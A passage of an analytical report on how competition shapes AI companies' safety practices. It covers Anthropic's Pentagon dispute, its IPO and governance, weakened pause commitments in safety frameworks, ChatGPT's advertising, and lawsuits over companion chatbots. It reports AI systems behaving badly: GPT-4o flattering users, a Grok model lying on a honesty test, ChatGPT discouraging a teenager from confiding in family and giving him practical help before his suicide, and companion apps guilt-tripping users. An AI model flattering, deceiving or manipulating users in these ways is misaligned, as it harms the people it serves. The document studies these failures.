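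Anthropic may have planned to release Claude once it no longer advanced the frontier, which would fit Amodei's belief that a careful company does more good by working at the frontier than by staying out. Board papers from before ChatGPT would show whether there was such a plan. If there wasn't, competition better explains the timing of the release.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's most expensive refusal was to let the American military use Claude without restrictions. It had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and in early 2026 labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which could keep it out of other companies' military work. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said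 ruled out the same uses.

Anthropic went to court over being designated a supply chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. An appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, because it accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The vote was 2–1, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). Anthropic included the Pentagon among the risks it described to investors (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

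This is the best evidence in the three histories that leaders' convictions matter, because Anthropic kept to its position after the government had made doing so costly. But the contract was small. Even if all $200 million had arrived in one year, it would have been about 4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion. Refusing may also have helped the company recruit researchers and win customers who shared its principles. If internal forecasts from before the break showed that managers expected the label to cost them billions, conviction would be the more likely explanation for the refusal.

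The refusal did little to keep advanced AI from the military, because OpenAI was ready to supply it. In the same week, Anthropic weakened the pause commitment in its safety framework.

### What brings in Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic went public as a company whose income depends on new models. Most customers pay by usage, and the five largest brought in about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. More than 80% of one quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A six-month pause in releasing models would not necessarily lose Anthropic that 80%, since many customers moved to the newest Claude simply because it was available, but it would give them more time to compare an ageing model with a rival's new one.

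Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that do not take such measures. Amodei had previously argued that safety leads to commercial success because businesses want models they can control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Both can be true, since customers reward reliability far more than they reward tests against rare catastrophes.

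Price competition is fierce too. OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July 2026, and Anthropic cut its Opus prices by 20% in September. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, costs half as much as Opus 5.5. Individual users matter mainly as a route to business customers, because people who like Claude at home recommend it at work. Anthropic calls them a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

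The $417 billion covers Anthropic's commitments since late 2025, while the amended prospectus gives a total of $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Only $69.8 billion of that total falls due within 12 months. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could have paid a year's commitments nearly twice over without selling shares to the public. If Anthropic does not pause for a few months, it can't say this is because it couldn't pay its bills, although it might fear losing customers or the lead.

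In June 2026, three days after its confidential filing, Anthropic announced that it was on a path towards AI that improves itself, and that the world needed a way to slow or pause development. Less than a week later, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist published a similar message, and OpenAI announced its own filing the same day. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* describes this sequence and quotes the safety campaigner Max Tegmark, who sees "well-meaning business leaders" caught in a race to the bottom. The two companies have different founders and legal forms but acted in nearly the same way at nearly the same time, as the incentives explanation predicts. Imitation could also explain the similarity, since each company knew what the other was doing.

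### Who can overrule Anthropic's leaders

Anthropic's founders tried to avoid OpenAI's weaknesses. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and it elects four of the seven directors. The trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but the directors it elects could. The founders control most other votes through their single special share. Thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks more like a body for good governance than for AI safety.

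A structure that keeps control from investors can also reduce oversight of managers. Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules and doesn't need an independent nominating committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, it used that exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee.

Axios had suggested that some investors might pay less for a public benefit corporation, and Anthropic warned investors that its mission could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. It still sold more shares than it had first planned, at $83 each, above its announced range of $70 to $78. That weakens the claim that investors only back companies that put profit first, though they may have judged that Anthropic would seldom act on the warning.

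The founders also have a lot of money at stake. Each has more than 240 million shares, counting certain options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the offer price, each founder's holding is worth about $20 billion. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would still leave each with about $4 billion. On the day of the listing, Amodei argued that the new money strengthened the company's resolve to do the right thing, Hindustan Times reported. A company with more cash can afford to refuse more, but its new shareholders and employees with valuable shares also have more to lose if it does.

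The founders' control will end one day. If fewer than three of them remain for 90 days in a row in the company that holds the special share, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share disappears, according to International Business Times. Anthropic would then have the same customers, rivals and costs but different people in control, as happened at the nursing homes that private equity funds bought. If it behaved as before, that would be better evidence for the structural account than anything in its first five years, unless the founders had left in a quarrel over safety.

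## How written safety commitments changed under competition

In the same week as its break with the Pentagon, Anthropic withdrew its best-known safety promise, to stop training or releasing models if its safeguards were not ready. The promise was in its safety framework, and Anthropic keeps dated copies of the old versions online, so anyone can see which words it removed and when.

### What a safety framework contains

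METR, the organisation that tests AI systems, proposed such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. In May 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write their own. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most of the frameworks work as if-then rules:

1. The company names a danger and sets a threshold, such as a model that could significantly help someone with a basic science degree to make a biological weapon.
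2. It tests its models, trying to bring out everything they can do, to see whether they are near the threshold.
3. If a model is close, the company adds safeguards. It may block certain questions, or tighten security around the model's weights, the internal numbers that a thief could copy and run elsewhere.
4. If the safeguards are not ready, the company holds the model back.

A careful company could lose the most ground to its rivals at the fourth step. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Some were firmer than others. Meta said it would "stop development" of any model that reached its critical threshold if nothing could reduce the risk. OpenAI promised not to release a model with "High" capability until it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks, which left OpenAI to decide what was sufficient.

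### Anthropic's promise, version by version

Anthropic (2023) presented its first Responsible Scaling Policy as "a public commitment to a concrete framework". The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter safeguards than the last. Soon afterwards, in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company described these as rules "we are unilaterally adopting" and called the promise to pause perhaps their most notable feature.

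Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) always had an exception for dangerous rivals. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how the exception went from covering a remote emergency to covering an ordinary business situation.

| Version | The promise | What a careless rival changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | The levels "implicitly" require a temporary pause in training if safeguards fall behind | Anthropic may loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a global catastrophe |
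| 2.0 to 2.2, October 2024 to May 2025 | "Not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophe without adequate safeguards | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival has passed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent ones |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause | Anthropic will delay a very capable model only if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards |

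The wording in the first row comes from PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, and that in the second row comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Under the old versions, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals did less, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do more.

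Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes its rewrite to "a collective action problem". The company divided its old promises into plans it will carry out whatever others do and recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. For example, security strong enough to stop government hackers was a promise and is now an industry recommendation.

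Anthropic also added a requirement to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally. If it decides to go ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. It must also publish a list of safety goals, which are "not hard commitments". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the result "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

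Some changes came shortly before a rule would have become harder to meet. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Later that month, it applied its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. Anthropic explained the narrower standard by saying that the danger at this level came mainly from many users getting round the filters, not from a few employees stealing the model.

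The second case concerns AI that does AI research. Anthropic (2026) announced on 10 February that its Opus 4.6 model had not reached the threshold of replacing a junior researcher, though "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, though the policy had not required one.

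These dates could mean that Anthropic loosens rules when they start to constrain it, or that it learns what is wrong with a rule only when it has to apply it. Anthropic has since tightened some of the text. In April 2026 it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. But version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, still includes the appendix on competitors.

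### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind made its rules depend on its rivals in this way before Anthropic did. In its first framework, in May 2024, it wrote that it would put a model on hold or take further protective steps if the model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that its own use of them might depend on whether others used them too.

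OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework that April. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It promised to check first that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions make the clause narrower than a right to match whatever a competitor does. But OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met them, and its leaders can overrule the internal group that advises them on safety.

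Companies with different founders and owners adopted nearly the same clause, as the incentives explanation predicts. Copying may explain part of the similarity. Williams and Freund point out that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Anthropic had broadened its exception in October 2024, a few months before Google and OpenAI wrote theirs. If they copied it, the imitation that Amodei counts on for his Race to the Top also spread the exceptions.

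### Two sets of marks

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, grades developers twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts marked nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. They gave marks in six areas, which the institute averaged into an overall grade.

| Company | Overall | Score (A = 4.0) | Safety framework |
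|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". These four companies also have the four highest grades. Four of the other five had never published a framework, so they had no such promise to weaken or drop.

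Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the experts share the institute's worries. They include Krueger, who objected to the word "accident", and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights and leave customers to add their own safety controls. The letter grades therefore depend partly on opinion, but anyone can check the finding about pause promises against the companies' texts.

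Another group of researchers scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The researchers say low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their criteria fall under the same four headings that the institute's reviewers used for frameworks, so the two sets of scores are not fully independent.

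They also calculated that a company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every point would score 54%, three times the median. This suggests that competition does not explain all the gaps. At least one competitor already follows each of those practices, so no single one is enough to make a company uncompetitive, although adopting them all would cost more.

### Rules that companies read narrowly

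A company can also keep the wording of a safety commitment but avoid following it. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes cases collected by The Midas Project, a watchdog group.

xAI's framework ruled out releasing a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing this rule, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company explained that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

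In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for hacking ability. Under its framework, that rating seemed to call for safeguards against the model acting on goals of its own. OpenAI said that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics who read the text disagreed that it was ambiguous.

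The same month, Google released an upgrade to Gemini's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new safety evaluations after a material increase in performance, but a spokesperson pointed to the evaluation of the older model. The spokesperson added that Google had run more tests without publishing them.

Competition may explain the hurry in all three cases, but xAI does not seem to have given up its promise gradually under pressure from rivals, since it set the rule aside within a week. Sloppiness or a wish to look responsible would also explain xAI's case. Gallagher's group wants outside enforcement and looks for violations, so its list can't show how often companies follow their rules.

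### Whether a lone pause would help

Anthropic (2026) said it made the rewrite because its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and it could not meet the strictest requirements alone. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work, argues in a longer defense that if Anthropic stopped and others did not, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the position that lets it do useful safety research.

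Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would alarm anyone. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. It can't show that the risk is high either, because a long laboratory trial it supported gave ambiguous results, and better models were out by the time the trial finished. Karnofsky thinks that a company that stopped work on such evidence would seem to be raising a false alarm.

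His third reason is that the promise distorted Anthropic's judgement. A finding that a model had crossed the next threshold could have forced a ruinous pause, so staff felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. Karnofsky does not think they gave in. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of incentives raises the same worry, because a severe penalty for an honest measurement gives people a reason to measure badly.

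The policy describes a collective-action problem, but Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, a voluntary agreement would not hold, and only a law with penalties would stop those companies.

Williams and Freund accept that the competitive problem is real, and they prefer an honest retreat over a promise that nobody would keep. But they argue that a pause by Anthropic would have credibly signaled that it took the danger seriously, and could have prompted governments to act. In their view, admitting high risk in a published report and going ahead anyway will not have that effect. They add that, by its own logic, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

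In Gan's model, restraint by one of the three developers still prevented some of the danger, which counts against the claim that stopping alone is useless. However, the model leaves out the loss Anthropic fears most, running short of money or computing power for safety research after falling behind.

Other critics object to how Anthropic presented the promise. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast, as Odysseus was bound so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Another points out that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky replies that he always expected the policy to change a great deal, and that it was meant to lead to regulation. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president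 and had a financial interest in the company through her. This is a reason to check his arguments carefully, but it does not refute them.

### A trapped company or an excuse

A company would write that it cannot stop alone whether it was trapped by competition or merely wanted to carry on. Readers therefore can't tell from the wording which is true of Anthropic, but its other conduct gives some clues.

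A company trapped by competition should be willing to bind itself if its rivals do the same. Anthropic did this in its appendix on competitors, which it would not have needed if competition were only an excuse. The terms are loose, though. The commitment applies only if Anthropic has "strong evidence" about every competitor that has built a comparable model or soon will, and Anthropic itself decides whether the evidence is strong enough.

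A company trapped by competition should want a strict law. Anthropic supported SB 53, the California law that makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it. But according to Gallagher, just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner document to comply and left its detailed promises in its voluntary policy. Its position was firmer by November 2026, when Amodei proposed legislation that would include audits and limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

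Finally, a company trapped by competition should find it very hard to slow down by itself. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It was also delaying the training of its latest model (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Amodei still called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic had therefore paused alone, in a limited form, nine months after declining to promise that it would. It can still sell its existing models during the pause, and it has not said that it would keep waiting if a rival overtook it.

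Competition probably explains much of the February rewrite, since Anthropic gave it as a reason in the text and the other companies' clauses also support this explanation. But Anthropic acted on a forecast, and wrote that the situation it feared, in which it stopped while careless rivals raced on, "has not yet arisen". The November pause suggests that Anthropic had more room to hold back than the rewrite implied, at least for a while.

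### The prediction from 2024

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who applied the selection argument to AI, predicted in July 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They were right about the most expensive promise, which four leading developers weakened within two years, and no court or regulator could object. They also expected legislators to start from the companies' own limits, and California, New York and the European Union did build their rules around the companies' frameworks. California can fine a company at most $1 million per violation.

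Anthropic did not drop every inconvenient commitment. It put its ASL-3 safeguards in place in May 2025 without proof that any model had crossed the threshold for them. The safeguards include classifiers, which are separate programs that scan questions and answers for help with weapons and sometimes block harmless requests. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have built such strong defences without its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0 of the policy kept the safeguards, and Williams and Freund found that it lowered none of the company's existing protections. Anthropic also built an automated system for finding ways round its own filters, meeting one of its new goals almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

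The promises that survived were those a company could keep without falling behind, as we would expect from the argument from constraint. A prediction limited to promises that require a company to stop would have been more accurate.

Some restrictions on Anthropic's models had little to do with its written rules, and a reader of those rules would not have predicted them. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown security flaws in software, and the company judged it too dangerous to release without strong restrictions. Hacking had never been a formal category in Anthropic's policy, and version 3.0 no longer mentioned it. In June, Anthropic released a successor with safeguards, Fable 5, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended on national security grounds.

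### What happens before a release

The Future of Life Institute's experts worked mainly from public documents and had to assume company reports were truthful. They could not assess how well companies protect their models' weights, because companies rarely disclose this. They also could not see companies' safety culture or how companies respond to unwelcome test results.

Much of the risk now arises inside the companies, before they release a model publicly. OpenAI told the institute that outsiders finished testing one of its models only "after some period of broad internal use". OpenAI was the only company to explain how its outside tests related to its internal use, so the others may do better or worse.

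Outsiders often learn that a company broke its safety commitments only because the company reports it, so a company that hid a serious lapse would have a cleaner public record than one that disclosed a minor lapse. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

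## Products built for attention and revenue

Outsiders can rarely watch a developer test a model before release, but anyone can use the finished product. If commercial incentives affect what a company builds, some of the effect should be visible in the product's answers.

### An update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users immediately complained that it praised whatever they wrote, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential".

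OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an April update made ChatGPT more flattering. During one stage of training, a model writes answers, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure things like whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

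The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group of users given a new version with everyone else's. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy that could confirm this. It released the update because users had liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call". On the Sunday after the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore an earlier version.

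*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation of the episode, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that people in the A/B test were more likely to come back to the new version every day. By then, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model was too eager to keep conversations going, but OpenAI gave more weight to the usage figures.

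### Error or incentive

Much of this episode looks like an error. OpenAI gained nothing from a chatbot that people mocked, and it withdrew the update within days. ChatGPT carried no advertising at the time, so an extra hour of chat with a free user cost the company money. A charity that trained its model on the same thumbs-up data could have made the same mistake. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, which is a mistake of method.

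But OpenAI's way of measuring success made this kind of error likely. Managers could see the return rate, while the testers could offer only a feeling, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that people will neglect what nobody can measure. OpenAI could have measured sycophancy, since Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

OpenAI's next decisions are better evidence about incentives, because by then it knew about the problem. Altman acknowledged that the restored version was also too flattering, but it was better at maths, science and coding than its predecessors, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which flattered less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford judged it safer, but some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange".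 He told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

The memo shows that competition put pressure on the people who set ChatGPT's personality, but not that they made the model less safe to reach the goal. Another update that month improved how ChatGPT responded to people in distress.

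Other developers face the same temptation. Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains on user approval will therefore tend to get a flattering model even if it doesn't intend to. Similarly, El and Zou's models began to make false claims when simulated customers chose the winning message.

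### Advertising in ChatGPT

Altman once called advertising in ChatGPT a "last resort", as Tangermann recalls in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust*. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would try it, and set out its rules in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026):

- Advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and they appear separately with a clear label.
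- Advertisers cannot see conversations or buy users' data.
- Users can always choose a version without advertisements, though they may have to pay for it.
- OpenAI does not try to maximise the time people spend in ChatGPT, and puts their trust ahead of revenue.

During the test, OpenAI would also show no advertisements to users it believed were under 18, and none near sensitive subjects such as health or politics.

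OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February, for users of the free version and of Go, which costs $8 a month. It chooses each advertisement by the topic of the conversation and, unless users switch this off, by their past chats and the advertisements they have responded to. Advertisers get only totals, such as the number of clicks, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

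Zoë Hitzig, who had worked on pricing and safety policy at OpenAI for two years, resigned the same day and explained why in The New York Times. She worried that advertisers could one day exploit what people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and religious doubts in the belief that it had "no ulterior agenda". She did not object to advertising itself, but she expected the first advertisements to follow the rules and later ones to break them, because OpenAI was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules" (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads*, 2026). Her example was Facebook, which promised its early users control over their data and a vote on its policies.

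Hitzig's prediction is unusually easy to check because OpenAI publishes its advertising rules. *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) noted on the second day that the company had kept the right to add new formats and ways of selling. OpenAI has used that right often, changing the rules four times between March and August, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026).

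OpenAI has, for example, loosened its rules on healthcare advertising, which it at first banned altogether. American hospitals can now advertise if OpenAI approves them case by case, and its policy also allows it to consider insurers and makers of dietary supplements, according to AdExchanger's *Healthcare Ads Are Coming To ChatGPT*. OpenAI still bars advertisements from health conversations it considers sensitive or personal, even when the user only implies an illness. But one agency that places hospital advertisements is targeting general questions, such as how to understand heart health, which the original rule seemed to exclude.

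In September OpenAI began testing ads that open a chat with the business's own AI agent when a user clicks on them (announced in OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*). Since 30 October its ad system has by default rewritten advertisers' text to suit the conversation, without needing the advertiser to approve each version, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Ads Turns On Automatic Ad Changes By Default*.

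Hitzig was right that the rules would loosen as the business grew, but OpenAI did not break a promise by relaxing the health restriction, which it had described as part of the test. There is no public evidence that it has broken the promises she cared about most, that advertisers would not influence ChatGPT's answers or see anyone's conversations. OpenAI reported in March that the advertisements had not affected consumer trust, but it was relying on its own measures only six weeks into the test.

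Advertising has changed OpenAI's incentives, even if it has not changed its answers. Each answer is another place for an advertisement, so a long conversation with a free user can now bring in money. By the end of August the advertising business was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and by October it covered 89 countries, according to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. OpenAI also sells an assistant called dots, which makes suggestions unprompted and can buy things for its owner. Digiday's *OpenAI hasn’t ruled out ads in ‘dots’, its always-on AI assistant* reports that the company may yet put advertising there. A paid suggestion from an assistant would be much harder to keep separate from its advice than a link below an answer.

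### Customers who pay for something else

Advertising still gives OpenAI only a small incentive to please free users. The company has more than a billion weekly users, so advertising revenue of $1 billion a year comes to about $1 per user, although those who see advertisements bring in more. A Go subscriber, by comparison, pays $96 a year. OpenAI says its long-term focus is on products people will pay for, and these figures support that. Businesses that use a model to write software or review contracts lose money when it flatters them, and they can switch to another supplier.

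Some customers also seem to reward restraint. In a Super Bowl commercial in February, Anthropic mocked advertisements in chatbots and promised that Claude would have none. AdExchanger's *In OpenAI's Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third* reports that people downloaded Claude roughly 225,000 times a day at the mid-February peak, compared with some 63,000 times a day the month before. A funny commercial with a huge audience would probably have raised downloads whatever it promised, so the promise probably explains only part of the increase.

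Companies that sell subscriptions still have an incentive to keep people talking. Turley set the goal of more daily users before ChatGPT had any advertisements, and people who use a chatbot every day are more likely to pay for it. Companion apps, which sell attachment to an artificial friend or lover, often rely on subscriptions.

### Chatbots and minors

OpenAI faced this problem in 2020, when a companion app called Replika was using its technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the technology answered questions about suicide and eating disorders, and sometimes got detailed and disturbing guidance. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm to users had been foreseen.

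Megan Garcia brought the best-known lawsuit against a companion app in 2024. She sued Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of them. She alleged that the company had designed the product to be addictive and released it without proper safeguards. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case in May 2025, and that November the company barred under-18s from open-ended chats. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had hired its founders and was also a defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. They did not disclose the terms, and no jury decided whether the design had caused the death.

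The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his suicide. ChatGPT had sometimes suggested a crisis line to him, but it had also discouraged him from telling his family about his suicidal thoughts and gave him practical help shortly before he died. His parents allege that OpenAI cut safety testing of GPT-4o to about a week to launch it before a Google event. If so, the case is a direct example of a race between companies. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that he had misused the product. By November 2025, the company faced five wrongful-death suits and had begun to scan conversations for signs of self-harm and let parents receive alerts.

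Documents have played the largest part in the case against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. New Mexico's attorney general obtained internal messages about Meta's AI companions and filed them in court. The messages indicate that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, approved minors' access to companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions, according to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). He opposed explicit conversations with minors but rejected parental controls, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*. One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for a way to turn the chatbots off, and that managers had refused because it was a "Mark decision". Meta accused the state of "cherry picking" documents. According to Common Dreams, New Mexico has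 since won a trial against the company, in litigation that covered much more than chatbots.

If the messages are accurate, they support character as an explanation at least as well as incentives. Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so investors could not have dismissed him for adding a parental switch, and his own staff wanted one. The published extracts do not give his reason. A message about losing teenage users to a rival would suggest that competition was the reason.

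### What social media companies agreed to

Critics of AI companies often cite social media because its history is long enough to show what became of early promises. Facebook settled with US regulators over its privacy promises in 2011. A quiz app later harvested data on up to 87 million people, and regulators sought a $5 billion penalty in 2019, as Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* recounts. The comparison is limited because Facebook never had a large subscription business to rely on.

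In August 2026, during a trial in California, Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years to settle claims by 47 states. The states had accused it of designing features of Facebook and Instagram to hook children and of hiding the risks, which Meta denies. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal within hours, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Even if Meta pays the full amount, the average yearly payment will be less than 1% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

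Some terms of Meta's $17 billion settlement with states depend on what its rivals do. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar terms, the limit falls to one hour. Meta owes about $5.3 billion of the money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar features and together pay the same amount, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

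A company under competitive pressure would ask for terms like these, because a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok instead. Meta also benefits if its rivals have to pay. It accepted the two-hour limit before any of them had agreed to anything, but only after dozens of states sued.

### Evidence that profit caused a harm

To show that profit caused a harm, one would have to establish that the product caused it, that the company knew or should have known, and that the company kept the product unchanged for money or users. Most of the cases above establish one or two of these.

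Causation is often the hardest part to prove. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or they may have used it more because they were lonely. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations, but some of them would have been ill without a chatbot.

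In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied how companion apps replied when users said goodbye. Across six popular apps, more than a third of the replies used some emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint of something the user would miss. Flourish, an app meant to improve wellbeing, never did this. The pressure was therefore a design choice rather than a technical requirement, though six apps are too few to show that the business model explains the difference.

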